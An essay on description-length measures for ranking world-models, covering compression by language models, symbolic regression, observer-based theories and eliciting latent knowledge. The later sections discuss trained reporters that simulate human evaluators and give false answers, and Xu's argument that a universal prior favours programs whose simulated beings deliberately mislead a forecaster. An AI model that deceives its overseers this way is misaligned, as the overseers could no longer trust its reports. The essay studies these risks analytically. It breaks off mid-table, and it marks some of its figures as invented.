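The simplest way to describe a network is to list its parameters. Delétang and colleagues measured several language models this way, allowing two bytes per parameter, and used the models to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, first excluding the model's own size and then including it.

| Compressor | Text only | Text and model |
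|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2% | 1,410.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model predicts best, but its parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the full description is about 140 times as long as the text. Compared with the small transformer, it saves 8.7 bytes per 100 bytes of text. At that rate, it would take about 1.6 terabytes of similar text to make up for its size. (The comparison somewhat favours the small transformer, which trained on the first tenth of this text.)

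Parameter counts also give very weak guarantees about new data. According to a standard result in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), if the correct rule has a description of *k* bits, a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with the data needs on the order of *k*/*ε* examples to reach an error rate of *ε*. The parameters of the largest Chinchilla model take about 1.1 trillion bits. Using that as *k*, an error rate of 1% would require roughly 100 trillion examples.

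A list of parameters gives only an upper limit on the length of a network's shortest description. Ordinary file compression hardly lowers that limit. Delétang and colleagues compressed the parameters of a 38-million-parameter transformer, and the result was still 92% of the original size with gzip and 89% with LZMA2. But the training program, its random seed and the data together also describe the network, because anyone who has them can repeat the training run and get the same parameters.

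### Paying only for predictions

A prequential code (from "predictive" and "sequential") transmits the labels while the network learns to predict them. The sender and receiver start with the same photographs and the same training program, including its random seed. The untrained network predicts the first label, and the sender uses that prediction to encode the actual label. Both sides then train the network on that label, predict the second, and so on. The total description length is the length of the training program plus the sum of the log losses on all the labels, each predicted before the network trains on it. The receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent its parameters.

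When a learner predicts each symbol from the earlier ones, the bits needed to describe the model are spread over the early predictions, when the learner has seen little data. For example, if 12 of 16 symbols are 1s, a learner using Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 14.9 bits. A coin model with its bias set to 3/4 in hindsight has a loss of 13.0 bits, so learning the bias added 1.9 bits.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the same difference to measure the complexity of a trained network. They subtract the finished network's log loss on its training labels from the total log loss of the predictions made during training. They prove that, on average, this difference, called regret, is at least as large as the description length of the parameters, in a code that gives shorter descriptions to parameters the training procedure produces more often.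 The proof requires that the network fit its training labels almost perfectly, but that those labels not be almost fully recoverable from its parameters. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether the regret behaves as their theory predicts. They trained 540 image classifiers with different settings on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. To save computing time, they added the training data in 40 blocks of increasing size instead of one label at a time. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. A rival measure, which estimates how much information the parameters contain about the training set, had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in log loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors.

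This is strong evidence that the regret measures something relevant, but it doesn't show that the regret is a better measure than held-out testing. The network predicts each block before training on it, so the prequential code already contains a series of held-out tests. A small gap between performance on old and new data also doesn't imply good predictions, because a network that has learned almost nothing does about equally badly on both.

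The prequential code has two drawbacks for ranking world-models. It requires the training data and repeated training, so it can't score a finished file on its own. Early mistakes also stay in a learner's total. Suppose one learner loses 1 bit per question for the first 1,000 questions and 0.5 bits after that, while another always loses 0.6. The first is the better forecaster from question 1,001 onwards, but its total remains higher until question 5,000.

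### Better codes for transformers

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for a better way to describe a transformer in a two-part code. They prove that some codes for transformers approach the best possible compression as the networks grow. For any dataset, once the networks are large enough, the shortest total description length in such a code exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant.

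The proof builds a transformer that works like a computer. Most of its weights are fixed and act as an interpreter, while a string of adjustable symbols in front of the input contains the program. Describing the network then takes about as many bits as the program, plus a constant for the interpreter. Unused program space adds no bits because its contents don't affect the output. The constant depends on the interpreter, so this measure also depends on the choice of reference machine.

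For training, Shaw and colleagues use a more flexible code that describes each weight by a range of likely values instead of an exact number. A weight takes few bits to describe if its exact value hardly matters, or if it is close to one of a few values that many weights share. They tested this code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. One network started with weights compiled from a correct program, and the others started with random weights. All the networks got every training example right.

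| Starting weights | Training goal | Model length (bits) | Loss on training labels (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Low log loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Short description | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Short description | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The code ranks the right network first by a very large margin, but training from random weights doesn't find it. In a smaller experiment, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure partly to the weights' shared code, which converged on a single typical value when the short solution needed several. In cases like the parity task, measuring description length could be more useful than an ordinary held-out test, because every network had perfect training accuracy but only the short one worked on longer strings. However, this is a single task, and the researchers built the short network from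 a program they already knew to be correct.

### Ranking explanations in words

When a language model writes down its hypotheses, we can measure the description length of the text instead of the network. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (Barber, Young and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of small coloured grids. GPT-4 proposed several rules for each puzzle. The researchers weighted each rule by its simplicity times its accuracy on the examples, then combined the rules' predictions for a new grid. They compared this method with Bayesian model averaging in which all the rules had equal priors.

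| Puzzle | Rules | Length and accuracy | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns stretch up or down | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Shape moves to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Columns stretch up or down | 20 | 60% | 64% |

Each grid has 25 cells, so the methods differ by four cells in the first result and by one cell, in the other direction, in the last. Three tasks, two of which use the same type of rule, are far too few to show which method is better.

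The experiment also barely tests a universal prior, because its simplicity score falls in a straight line from the shortest rule to the longest. Rules of 30, 40 and 50 bits get scores of 1, 1/2 and about 0, whereas a universal prior would give them weights in the ratio 1 to 1/1,024 to 1/1,048,576. The straight-line score also depends on the other candidates, so adding a useless rule of 130 bits changes the first three scores to 1, 0.9 and 0.8. In addition, the two methods measure accuracy differently, so even a large and consistent gap between them might not come from the preference for short rules.

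### World-models written as code

A program is easier to measure than a network and less ambiguous than an English sentence. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a growing line of work in which a language model writes ordinary code that simulates its environment and predicts what each action will do. People can inspect such a world-model, replay past events in it and check its predictions.

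Several of these systems include a preference for short programs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a method that looks for the smallest program that matches another agent's next action, and cites Solomonoff as the justification. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), the system multiplies a program's error by a fixed factor for each step in the program. If the factor is 1.1, an extra step has to reduce the error by about 9% to be worthwhile. Under MDL, by contrast, an extra bit of program only has to shorten the encoding of the whole record by one bit.

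In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) measured how simplifying a world-model affects a coding agent's score. The agents played 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose rules the player must discover by playing. One version of the agent described the game only in words, and a second also had to write a simulation of it. A third was also repeatedly told to simplify its simulation by removing unnecessary distinctions and replacing special cases with general rules. A fourth also had to check that its simulation reproduced every recorded screen exactly. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with a human player.

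| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Code | Code, simplified | Code, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Simplification changed the score by −2.94, +8.38, +7.19 and +3.39 points, an average gain of 4.0. Later levels put the agent in new situations, so this is some evidence that simpler simulations work better in unfamiliar situations. But the simplifying agents also used 1.7 to 2.6 times as much computing, by Rodionov's measure. Extra reasoning effort raised the scores of every version, so the gain may have come partly from more reasoning. Each agent played each game only once, and Rodionov reports that results on a single game can vary greatly between runs.

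These results don't show whether counting length adds anything to held-out testing. The agents followed general advice about simplicity and never calculated a length, and no version chose between rival simulations by how well they predicted held-out screens. The exact check uses only past screens, and Rodionov didn't test it without simplification, so we can't tell whether a checked simulation benefits from being shorter. The question may also matter less for stronger agents, since the version that only had to describe the game in words completed all 183 levels with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort.

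### Ranking physical formulas

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements, is a cleaner test because a formula is a very short program. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Deaglan Bartlett, Harry Desmond and Pedro Ferreira, 2022) introduced a method that tries every formula up to a certain size and ranks them by description length. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) reviews the results.

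The main parts of the description length are the formula's structure, the values of its parameters, and the log loss on the measurements. Encoding the structure takes *k* × log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, where *k* is the total number of operators, variables and parameters in the formula and *n* is the number of distinct symbols they are drawn from. With *k* = 5 and *n* = 4, the structure takes ten bits.

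Stating a parameter with more digits takes more bits, but rounding it makes the fit worse. The best compromise is to state it in steps of √(12/*I*), where *I* (the Fisher information) measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. For the bias of a nearly fair coin, *I* is about four times the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the best step is about 0.017, which leaves 58 possible values between 0 and 1 and takes about six bits. After a million tosses, the best step is about 0.0017, which takes about nine bits. This method uses more digits only when there is enough data to justify them, whereas Delétang and colleagues used a fixed two bytes per parameter.

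Desmond applied the method to the expansion of the universe. The standard formula for the expansion rate is the Friedmann equation, which includes matter and dark energy. On 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies, the best formula had a description length 7.12 nats (10.3 bits) shorter than the Friedmann equation's, which means odds of about 1,240 to 1 in its favor. On 1,590 exploding stars, a different formula had a description length 4.91 nats (7.1 bits) shorter than the Friedmann equation's.

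Desmond doesn't conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. All three formulas fit the data about equally well, and the winners rank higher mainly because they are shorter. But the formulas differ greatly outside the range of the data. At redshift 10, when the universe was much younger, the first winner implies an expansion rate 11 times today's, and the second about 534,000 times. The Friedmann equation gives about 20 times, assuming that matter makes up 30% of the total today. At least one of the winners must therefore be badly wrong there, despite its high rank on the data.

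Desmond describes a test on artificial galaxy measurements, generated from a known law with realistic noise and a realistic range. The highest-ranked formulas did not behave like that law at very low accelerations, so a short description that fits the data may still be wrong outside the range of the data.

The result can also depend on the language used to measure length, just as it depends on the choice of reference machine. One study of the very early universe had only three measured numbers for choosing between formulas. The basic code ranked a strange chain of four nested exponentials first, and one version of it ranked the Starobinsky model, a leading theory, only 1,272nd. When Desmond instead used a code based on formulas from existing theories, more familiar-looking formulas ranked first.

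We need new data to find out whether ranking by length improves predictions. In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (2026), Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues used seven known formulas to generate noisy training sets of 100 points each. For each formula, they created 100 altered versions that fitted the training data better than the original did. They then ranked all the candidates by several criteria and tested them on 10,000 new points.

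| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula |
|---|---|
| Description length | 5.14 |
| BIC | 6.00 |
| Corrected AIC | 7.42 |
| AIC | 8.85 |
| Bootstrap estimate of error | 31.71 |
| Training error alone | 61.71 |

On six of the seven problems, the formulas that ranked highest by description length also had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new points. This is the clearest evidence that taking description length into account can improve predictions. But BIC, which penalises only the number of parameters, did almost as well, so measuring the length of the whole formula may add little. The test also favoured short formulas, because Soltani and colleagues made the false candidates by replacing part of the true formula with a random expression, which usually made it longer.

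Results on real data have been less favourable. Soltani and colleagues cite a study by Fitria Wulandari Ramlan and others that compared similar criteria on 20 datasets and found none that was reliable on all of them. Criteria that mainly measured accuracy often chose formulas that were too complex, and criteria that favoured simplicity chose ones that were too simple.

Soltani and colleagues didn't compare description length with the most obvious alternative, fitting every candidate to 80 of the 100 points and choosing the one that best predicts the other 20. Description length would have an advantage with so few points, because it can use all 100 for fitting. To see whether that advantage lasts, we would need to repeat the comparison with 1,000 and 10,000 points, and with test points outside the range of the training data.

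## Can models be ranked without agreeing on what the world is made of?

The rival formulas for the expansion of the universe all described the same two quantities, redshift and expansion rate, so it was clear where they differed. The ranking score can also compare models that have no terms in common, because it requires only a stream of data and programs that assign probabilities to it.

Suppose a thermometer records the temperature at one end of a metal rod, and three programs predict its readings. The particle model simulates jostling atoms. The field model treats heat as a smooth quantity that spreads along the rod. The third program is a neural network whose parameters nobody can interpret. The table gives invented figures in bits.

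| | Program length | Log loss per day | Score after 1 day | Score after 20 days | Score after 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle model | 9,000 | 40,500 | 49,500 | 819,000 | 8,109,000 |
| Field model | 2,000 | 41,000 | 43,000 | 822,000 | 8,202,000 |
| Network | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 860,000 | 8,060,000 |

The field model ranks first initially because it is short, then the particle model passes it, and the network has the best score after 200 days. Ranking them doesn't require anyone to decide whether heat is a substance or a kind of motion, or to find the part of the network that represents an atom.

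Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, applies this idea to physics as a whole. An observer's experience is a growing string of bits, and the observer constructs every ontology, or list of the kinds of things that exist, from that string. To compare theories, people need to agree only on whether two finite strings are the same. The theories don't have to cover the same subject. A model of the solar system predicts the planets but not the cars in the street, so Hutter adds to the model's length the length of a table of all the observations it fails to predict. Observations that none of the theories predicts add the same amount to every score, so we can leave them out.

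Assumptions about what the world is made of can still affect the ranking through the choice of reference machine, the way we code observations, and the link between a modelled world and the observer's data.

### The machine and the code

Some reference machines have assumptions about the world built into their basic operations. If a machine can move a particle under a force in one instruction, the particle model might shrink from 9,000 bits to 1,000, and it would rank above the field model from the first day. A machine that updates a whole grid of values at once would favour the field model instead.

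*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes using physics to choose the reference machine. It defines a message's complexity by physical volume, gives six other versions that include energy and action, and argues that this makes the choice objective. This approach might settle disputes among people who accept the same physics. But it uses one theory of volume and energy to help rank all the others, including its rivals, before any data arrive.

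The coding of observations raises a similar problem. We could record whether the indicator light is on at each step, or whether it has changed since the last step. If we keep the first symbol as it is, 01010101 becomes 01111111 in the second coding. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) proves that this choice adds no freedom beyond the choice of machine, for any computable, reversible recoding that replaces one bit at a time and never revises earlier bits. This is because recoding leaves the complete set of universal machines unchanged, as we saw with renamed outputs. The "onn" language that favoured model C, which stops alternating after 16 steps, is also such a recoding.

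The theorem doesn't cover the decision about what to record. A camera that stores only average brightness discards information that no recoding can restore. Log loss also counts every recorded bit equally. Suppose a street camera records ten million hard-to-predict bits a day about moving leaves and 100 about a traffic light. A model that predicts the leaves well enough to save 1% of their bits saves 100,000 a day, while a perfect model of the traffic light saves at most 100. So whoever aims the camera and sets its resolution has already judged what matters.

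### The cost of finding the observer

A theory of the whole universe doesn't directly predict what any one observer will see. Hutter therefore splits a complete theory into two programs. The first generates the history of the universe, coded as a long string, and the second reads that string and extracts the observer's data. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter's rule selects the one with the smallest

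length of the theory + length of the instructions that locate the observer.

For theories that give only probabilities, we add the log loss, which turns the total into the ranking score.

Hutter illustrates the need for the second term with a universe made by writing all the binary numbers (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) one after another. A very short program prints this string, and every finite record appears in it somewhere, including a complete digital film of our universe. Suppose an observer's data so far are 1001, which is the ninth number in the list. Nine in binary is also 1001, so specifying where the data are takes as many bits as the data themselves, and the theory predicts nothing. These four bits also appear a little earlier by chance, but for long records such coincidences usually save very little.

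The rule can also compare the old Earth-centred model of astronomy with the Sun-centred one. The Earth-centred model describes the planets roughly as we see them, while the Sun-centred model needs extra instructions to convert its positions into the view from a moving Earth. Hutter gives no figures for this case, so the table uses invented ones for an astronomical record of 100,000 bits.

| | Theory | Locating the observer | Correcting errors | Total |
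|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-centred | 3,000 | 100 | 9,000 | 12,100 |
| Sun-centred | 1,500 | 500 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| All binary numbers | 50 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,050 |

Picking out an observer in an enormous universe takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars have ever existed, so it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Choosing Earth from eight planets takes three more, and choosing one person from seven billion takes 33. The total of 111 bits is about as much information as 14 typed characters, so a small gain in simplicity or accuracy can justify a theory in which we occupy no special place in the universe.

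The locating instructions have to use the theory's own terms. If the theory describes a world of atoms, they must identify the atoms that make up the camera's sensor and explain how to turn their charges into bits. If it describes a world of fields, they must explain how to get the data from field values in some region of space. The theories therefore don't need a common vocabulary, but the length of each theory's translation into data counts against it, so an accurate theory can rank low because its translation is long.

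The data also don't determine which code describes the world and which does the translation. The two programs together form a single program that prints the observer's data, and moving code from one to the other doesn't change the total length. Hutter treats the division as real because he assumes that an objective, computable world exists and that the observer is a computable process within it.

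### Starting from the observer

Müller's *Law without law* starts with an observer state, a finite string of bits that holds all of an observer's memories and current observations. It assumes no external world at this stage. The state grows one bit at a time, and the chance of each new bit is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. Müller doesn't choose a reference machine, and counts a result as a prediction of the theory only if it holds on every universal machine.

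Something like an external world then emerges from the mathematics. Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes a computable source. Müller instead uses the mixture itself as the source and proves that, for any computable law *μ*, the chances of new observations converge to those of *μ* with probability at least

2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>,

where *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest description of the law. For a law that takes 20 bits, this is about one in a million. Once the chances have converged, the observer's experience continues as if a program for *μ* were producing it. That program starts in a simple state and then runs according to fixed rules, which Müller compares to the Big Bang and the laws of physics. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, describes the computations that play the part of external worlds as extremely convenient, and hence meaningful, fictions.

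This approach needs no locating instructions, because an observer state isn't located anywhere. Some cosmological theories imply that random fluctuations occasionally produce a "Boltzmann brain" with false memories of a life on Earth. If such a brain were in exactly the same state as a person on a planet, Hutter's rule would need a few bits to specify which of them was the observer. Müller holds that the question has no answer because both are the same observer state, and that an observer in that state should expect the regularities in its memory to continue.

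The theorem gives only weak support for the claim that we should expect a world like ours. A simple law has a higher guaranteed chance than a complex one, but any realistic physics takes thousands of bits to describe, so its guaranteed chance is tiny. Müller also doesn't know whether the chances always converge to some computable law. He acknowledges another flaw in the model, that its observers can never forget anything because each state contains all the earlier ones.

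*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) raises the more basic objection that a string with probabilities for its next state looks much like an outside scientist's description of an observer, with the scientist left out. Müller's theory doesn't assume atoms or fields, but it does assume strings of bits, an order in which they arrive, and a distinction between what is computable and what isn't.

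### Programs that no evidence can separate

Suppose a spacecraft travels so far away that, because the universe is expanding, no signal from it can ever reach us again. A program called Stay continues to apply the laws of physics to the crew. Another program, Vanish, has the same laws plus a rule that deletes anything that can no longer affect us. Both programs assign the same probability to everything we could ever observe.

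If Vanish is 30 bits longer, the odds in favour of Stay are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, to 1. No observation can change them. On another reference machine, Vanish could be the shorter program by 30 bits, and the odds would be about a billion to 1 in its favour, but our forecasts would be the same.

For an instrumentalist, programs are only tools for forecasting, so Stay and Vanish are two ways of writing the same model, and only their combined weight matters. Hutter seems to take this view when he calls ontologies "pure 'imagination'". The view also fits the earlier result that the Solomonoff mixture doesn't determine the weights of individual models.

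A realist would say that the weights measure how strongly we should believe in the world each program describes, so we have excellent reason to think that the crew still exist. Hutter's work also gives this reading some support. He calls program length a "quantitative objective way to decide" between theories whose predictions can't yet be told apart, such as string theory and the standard model of particle physics combined with gravity. He also suggests that if the first program in the best pair describes a substantial world, that might count as evidence for an objective reality.

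On the realist reading, the choice of programming language could easily decide which theory of physics wins. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model with gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, that the shortest one might take a tenth of that, or roughly 16,000 bits, and that string theory would need about the same. A translator between two programming languages may be longer than 16,000 bits. The same uncertainty affects the question of whether other universes exist, because Hutter shows that a program generating every computable universe, with instructions for finding ours, is only a fixed number of bits longer than a program for ours alone.

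The instrumentalist reading is enough for someone who only wants forecasts, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to launch the spacecraft. That decision depends on whether the crew will keep living after contact ends, and forecasts of our own observations don't cover that. Anyone who cares about things outside the data needs beliefs about them, and when programs make identical predictions, those beliefs come from the prior.

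### Good forecasts without the law behind them

A model's predictions may also reveal little about whether it has learned the better of two accounts of the world. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions accurately by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to falling objects and tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network takes the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. When it predicted the next positions in new systems, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the bodies stayed still.

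They then trained the network further to report the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and in three the force didn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on the answers of a simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses, it found Newton's law every time.

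This is strong evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law to a new task, but it doesn't show that the network predicted orbits badly or in the wrong way. The simulated planets didn't attract each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's laws were enough to predict the whole record. Newton's law could have improved the forecasts only slightly. Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again found a wrong formula, but two bodies that attract only each other still move in ellipses.

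A simpler test used an agent that moves left, moves right or stays put at each step along a line of up to five positions. The network is given only the moves. Vafa and colleagues assigned each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that tracks the position should give the same answer for any two histories that end in the same place, and often different answers for histories that end in different places. They ran a similar test on the board game Othello, again giving the network only the list of moves. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

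| Network | Five positions: same place treated alike | Five positions: different places told apart | Othello: same board treated alike | Othello: different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer recurrent design) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Before this test, each network's top prediction for the next move was legal every time on the line and at least 99.6% of the time in Othello. The networks confused different Othello boards more often when the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, its version often had pieces wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had kept about as much information about the board as predicting the next move requires. Perfect forecasts of the rest of the game would require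 more, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a few of the forces in five solar systems and asked them for the rest. Most answers were poor, but the test was small and the models are now old.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the data were coded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with an unrelated random representation of each bin. It had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to work out gravity. In experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of bins increased the data needed to learn an equally good map by a factor of about 2.2. Recoding the data can therefore make a large difference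 to a real network, although Müller's theorem shows that it makes little difference to Solomonoff induction in the long run.

Liu and colleagues then used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They measured how accurately a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity could estimate the orbit's shape and the force, with 1 as a perfect score.

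| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |

Given 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. Given two, it seems to calculate the force, as in Newton's theory. These interpretations are uncertain because information can be readable from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because using many positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Ranking by prediction would therefore put it first, but it could still fail badly if, for example, a spacecraft fired its engine. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that works with forces could cope with situations unlike its training data.

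A designer can also supply the ontology directly. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts general sequence models with a network built to represent separate bodies and the forces between pairs of them. Researchers can recover the force law from this network. This approach works when the designer already knows which things and relations matter.

### Finding the lamp inside a network

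Suppose a network predicts pictures from a camera pointed at a lamp, and we want to use the network's internal variables to find out whether the lamp is on. The network may have no single variable for "on". It may represent voltages and patterns of light, or something we have no word for. Matching the contents of a model to the things people care about is the ontology identification problem.

An obvious approach is to train a reporter, a small program that reads the network's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People look at the camera's pictures and supply the correct answers for training. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu pointed out in 2021 that this could produce either of two different reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes them as a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports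 what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

While the camera works properly, both reporters give the same answers. Suppose someone turns off the lamp and tapes a photograph of the lit lamp over the lens. If the network represents the tampering, the translator reports that the lamp is off. The simulator reports that it is on, because a person looking at the picture would think so.

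A preference for short programs can rank the wrong program first. Suppose the translator needs 5,000 bits because "on" corresponds to a complicated pattern in the network, while the simulator needs 800 because the network already has a good model of how people interpret pictures. If both fit every training answer, the simulator ranks higher by 4,200 bits. If the network had a simple variable for the lamp, the translator could be the shorter program. Mistakes in the training answers also favour the simulator. If people regularly mistake a reflection for a lit lamp, the simulator predicts those mistakes, while the translator needs extra bits to encode them.

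Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove related results for a system trained on feedback about its answers. They consider systems that would earn the best possible feedback under any change in conditions. If the evaluators make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every such system simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may produce either a system that simulates them or an honest one, unless something besides the feedback favours honesty.

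The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work from 2022 by Collin Burns and colleagues, who, without using labelled answers, found patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether statements are true. But such methods can succeed only if the model contains something that corresponds to the question. Friedl and colleagues assume it does, because in their theory the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They leave open what an honest answer would be if the system had no matching variable.

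*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions under which a match is certain to exist. Suppose two cameras film the lamp, and either picture alone is enough to tell whether the lamp is on. Suppose also that once we know whether it is on, the remaining details of one picture give no information about the other. Then "the lamp is on" meets both conditions. Any other model that makes the same predictions, and whose own hidden variables fully explain why the pictures are related, must contain enough information to tell whether the lamp is on.

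To see why, suppose the other model's variables left open whether the lamp was on. Each picture could then show it either on or off, yet the two pictures would always agree, so the variables would not have fully explained the relation between them. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if we can't read a concept from each picture separately, another model can make the same predictions without containing that concept. That model could, for example, use the whole first picture as its hidden variable.

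A coin's exact bias fails this test because no finite series of tosses determines it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium passes, at least approximately, because it can be estimated from any sizeable portion of the gas. This may be one reason people and neural networks often arrive at similar concepts.

The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but not that a short reporter can find it. It also requires both models to divide the observations in the same way, here into two pictures, so it presupposes some agreement about the world. The theorem still holds approximately if a picture occasionally fails to show whether the lamp is on, but it limits only the average error. Tampering that happens once in a million pictures barely changes that average, so the other model could lack the information in exactly those cases.

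## Could high-ranking programs be deliberately misleading?

The human simulator gives false answers only because a picture can fool people. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior also gives weight to programs containing simulated beings who deliberately mislead the forecaster in order to influence it. Mark Xu set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). If the argument is correct, a program with a perfect record could fail when its forecast matters most.

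### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a government uses Solomonoff induction to choose between two plans. It supplies years of camera recordings, adds a description of each plan, and asks what the cameras will show next. One program that fits the recordings simulates our universe and outputs what the cameras see. Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what our cameras recorded. They reproduce the recordings at the place where the program reads its output. When asked about the plans, they switch to whatever output will make the government choose the plan they prefer.

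The argument has six premises:

1. Some short programs simulate a universe in which reasoning beings with goals evolve.
2. Some of these beings work out which short programs simulate them, and where such a program might read its output.
3. They can control what happens at that place.
4. They care enough about other universes to pay for influence there.
5. They can find out where someone uses a universal prior for an important decision, and can reproduce the data that the forecaster has seen.
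6. The program that simulates them is short enough to compete with honest models of the same data.

For the first premise, Xu relies on Conway's Game of Life, which programmers competing to write short code have written in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that an eight-byte starting pattern could lead to intelligent life, but doesn't name one. Xu also guesses that the rules, the pattern and the reading instructions together take about 16 bytes, or anywhere from 10 to 1,000. A universal prior doesn't penalize programs for long running times, so the simulation can run for as long as evolution needs.

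The second and third premises concern the output. A program might read one cell of the grid every million steps, so beings who controlled that cell would control the forecast. But they couldn't control the cell before they existed. Xu replies that the program can start reading later, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and that the honest model needs a starting time too.

One objection to the fourth premise is that beings with opposite aims would cancel each other out, so none of them would try. Xu suggests that a hundred such groups could each act with a probability of 1%. This would reduce each group's weight by only about seven bits, and any group that acted would usually have little competition.

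The program with the beings specifies only a universe and where in it to read the output. Model C's program has to describe the switch from alternation to ones, but this program needs no such description because the beings decide when to depart from the data.

Xu compares this to an imaginary version of Python that ignores every character unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to use that command, which also bypasses any safety feature the new language might have. Similarly, the shortest program for our data might work by simulating someone else's universe.

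### Counting the bits

The sixth premise compares ranking scores. The honest model needs bits to specify a physical theory and instructions that locate the observer, as in Hutter's rule. The other program needs bits to specify a universe with manipulators in it, a place to read in that universe, and the manipulators' choice of this data stream over all the others they might have imitated.

This last penalty arises because the manipulators have to divide their influence. If they imitate a million streams equally often, each stream gets a millionth of their weight, a penalty of about 20 bits. They also need almost as many bits to single out our universe as it takes to describe it in the honest model. They save bits only by ignoring universes and places that don't interest them.

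Xu roughly guesses at part of this saving. Perhaps one universe in a million to a billion uses a reference machine that gives the manipulators' own universe a short program, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest would save 30 to 40 bits. The manipulators can also ignore the inside of stars, empty space and other places nobody uses as a source of data.

The figures in the table are invented. They assume that both programs have fitted the recordings equally well.

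| Cost in bits | Honest model | Manipulators, first case | Manipulators, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe that the program simulates | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Place where it reads its output | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the beings try this at all | – | 10 | 10 |
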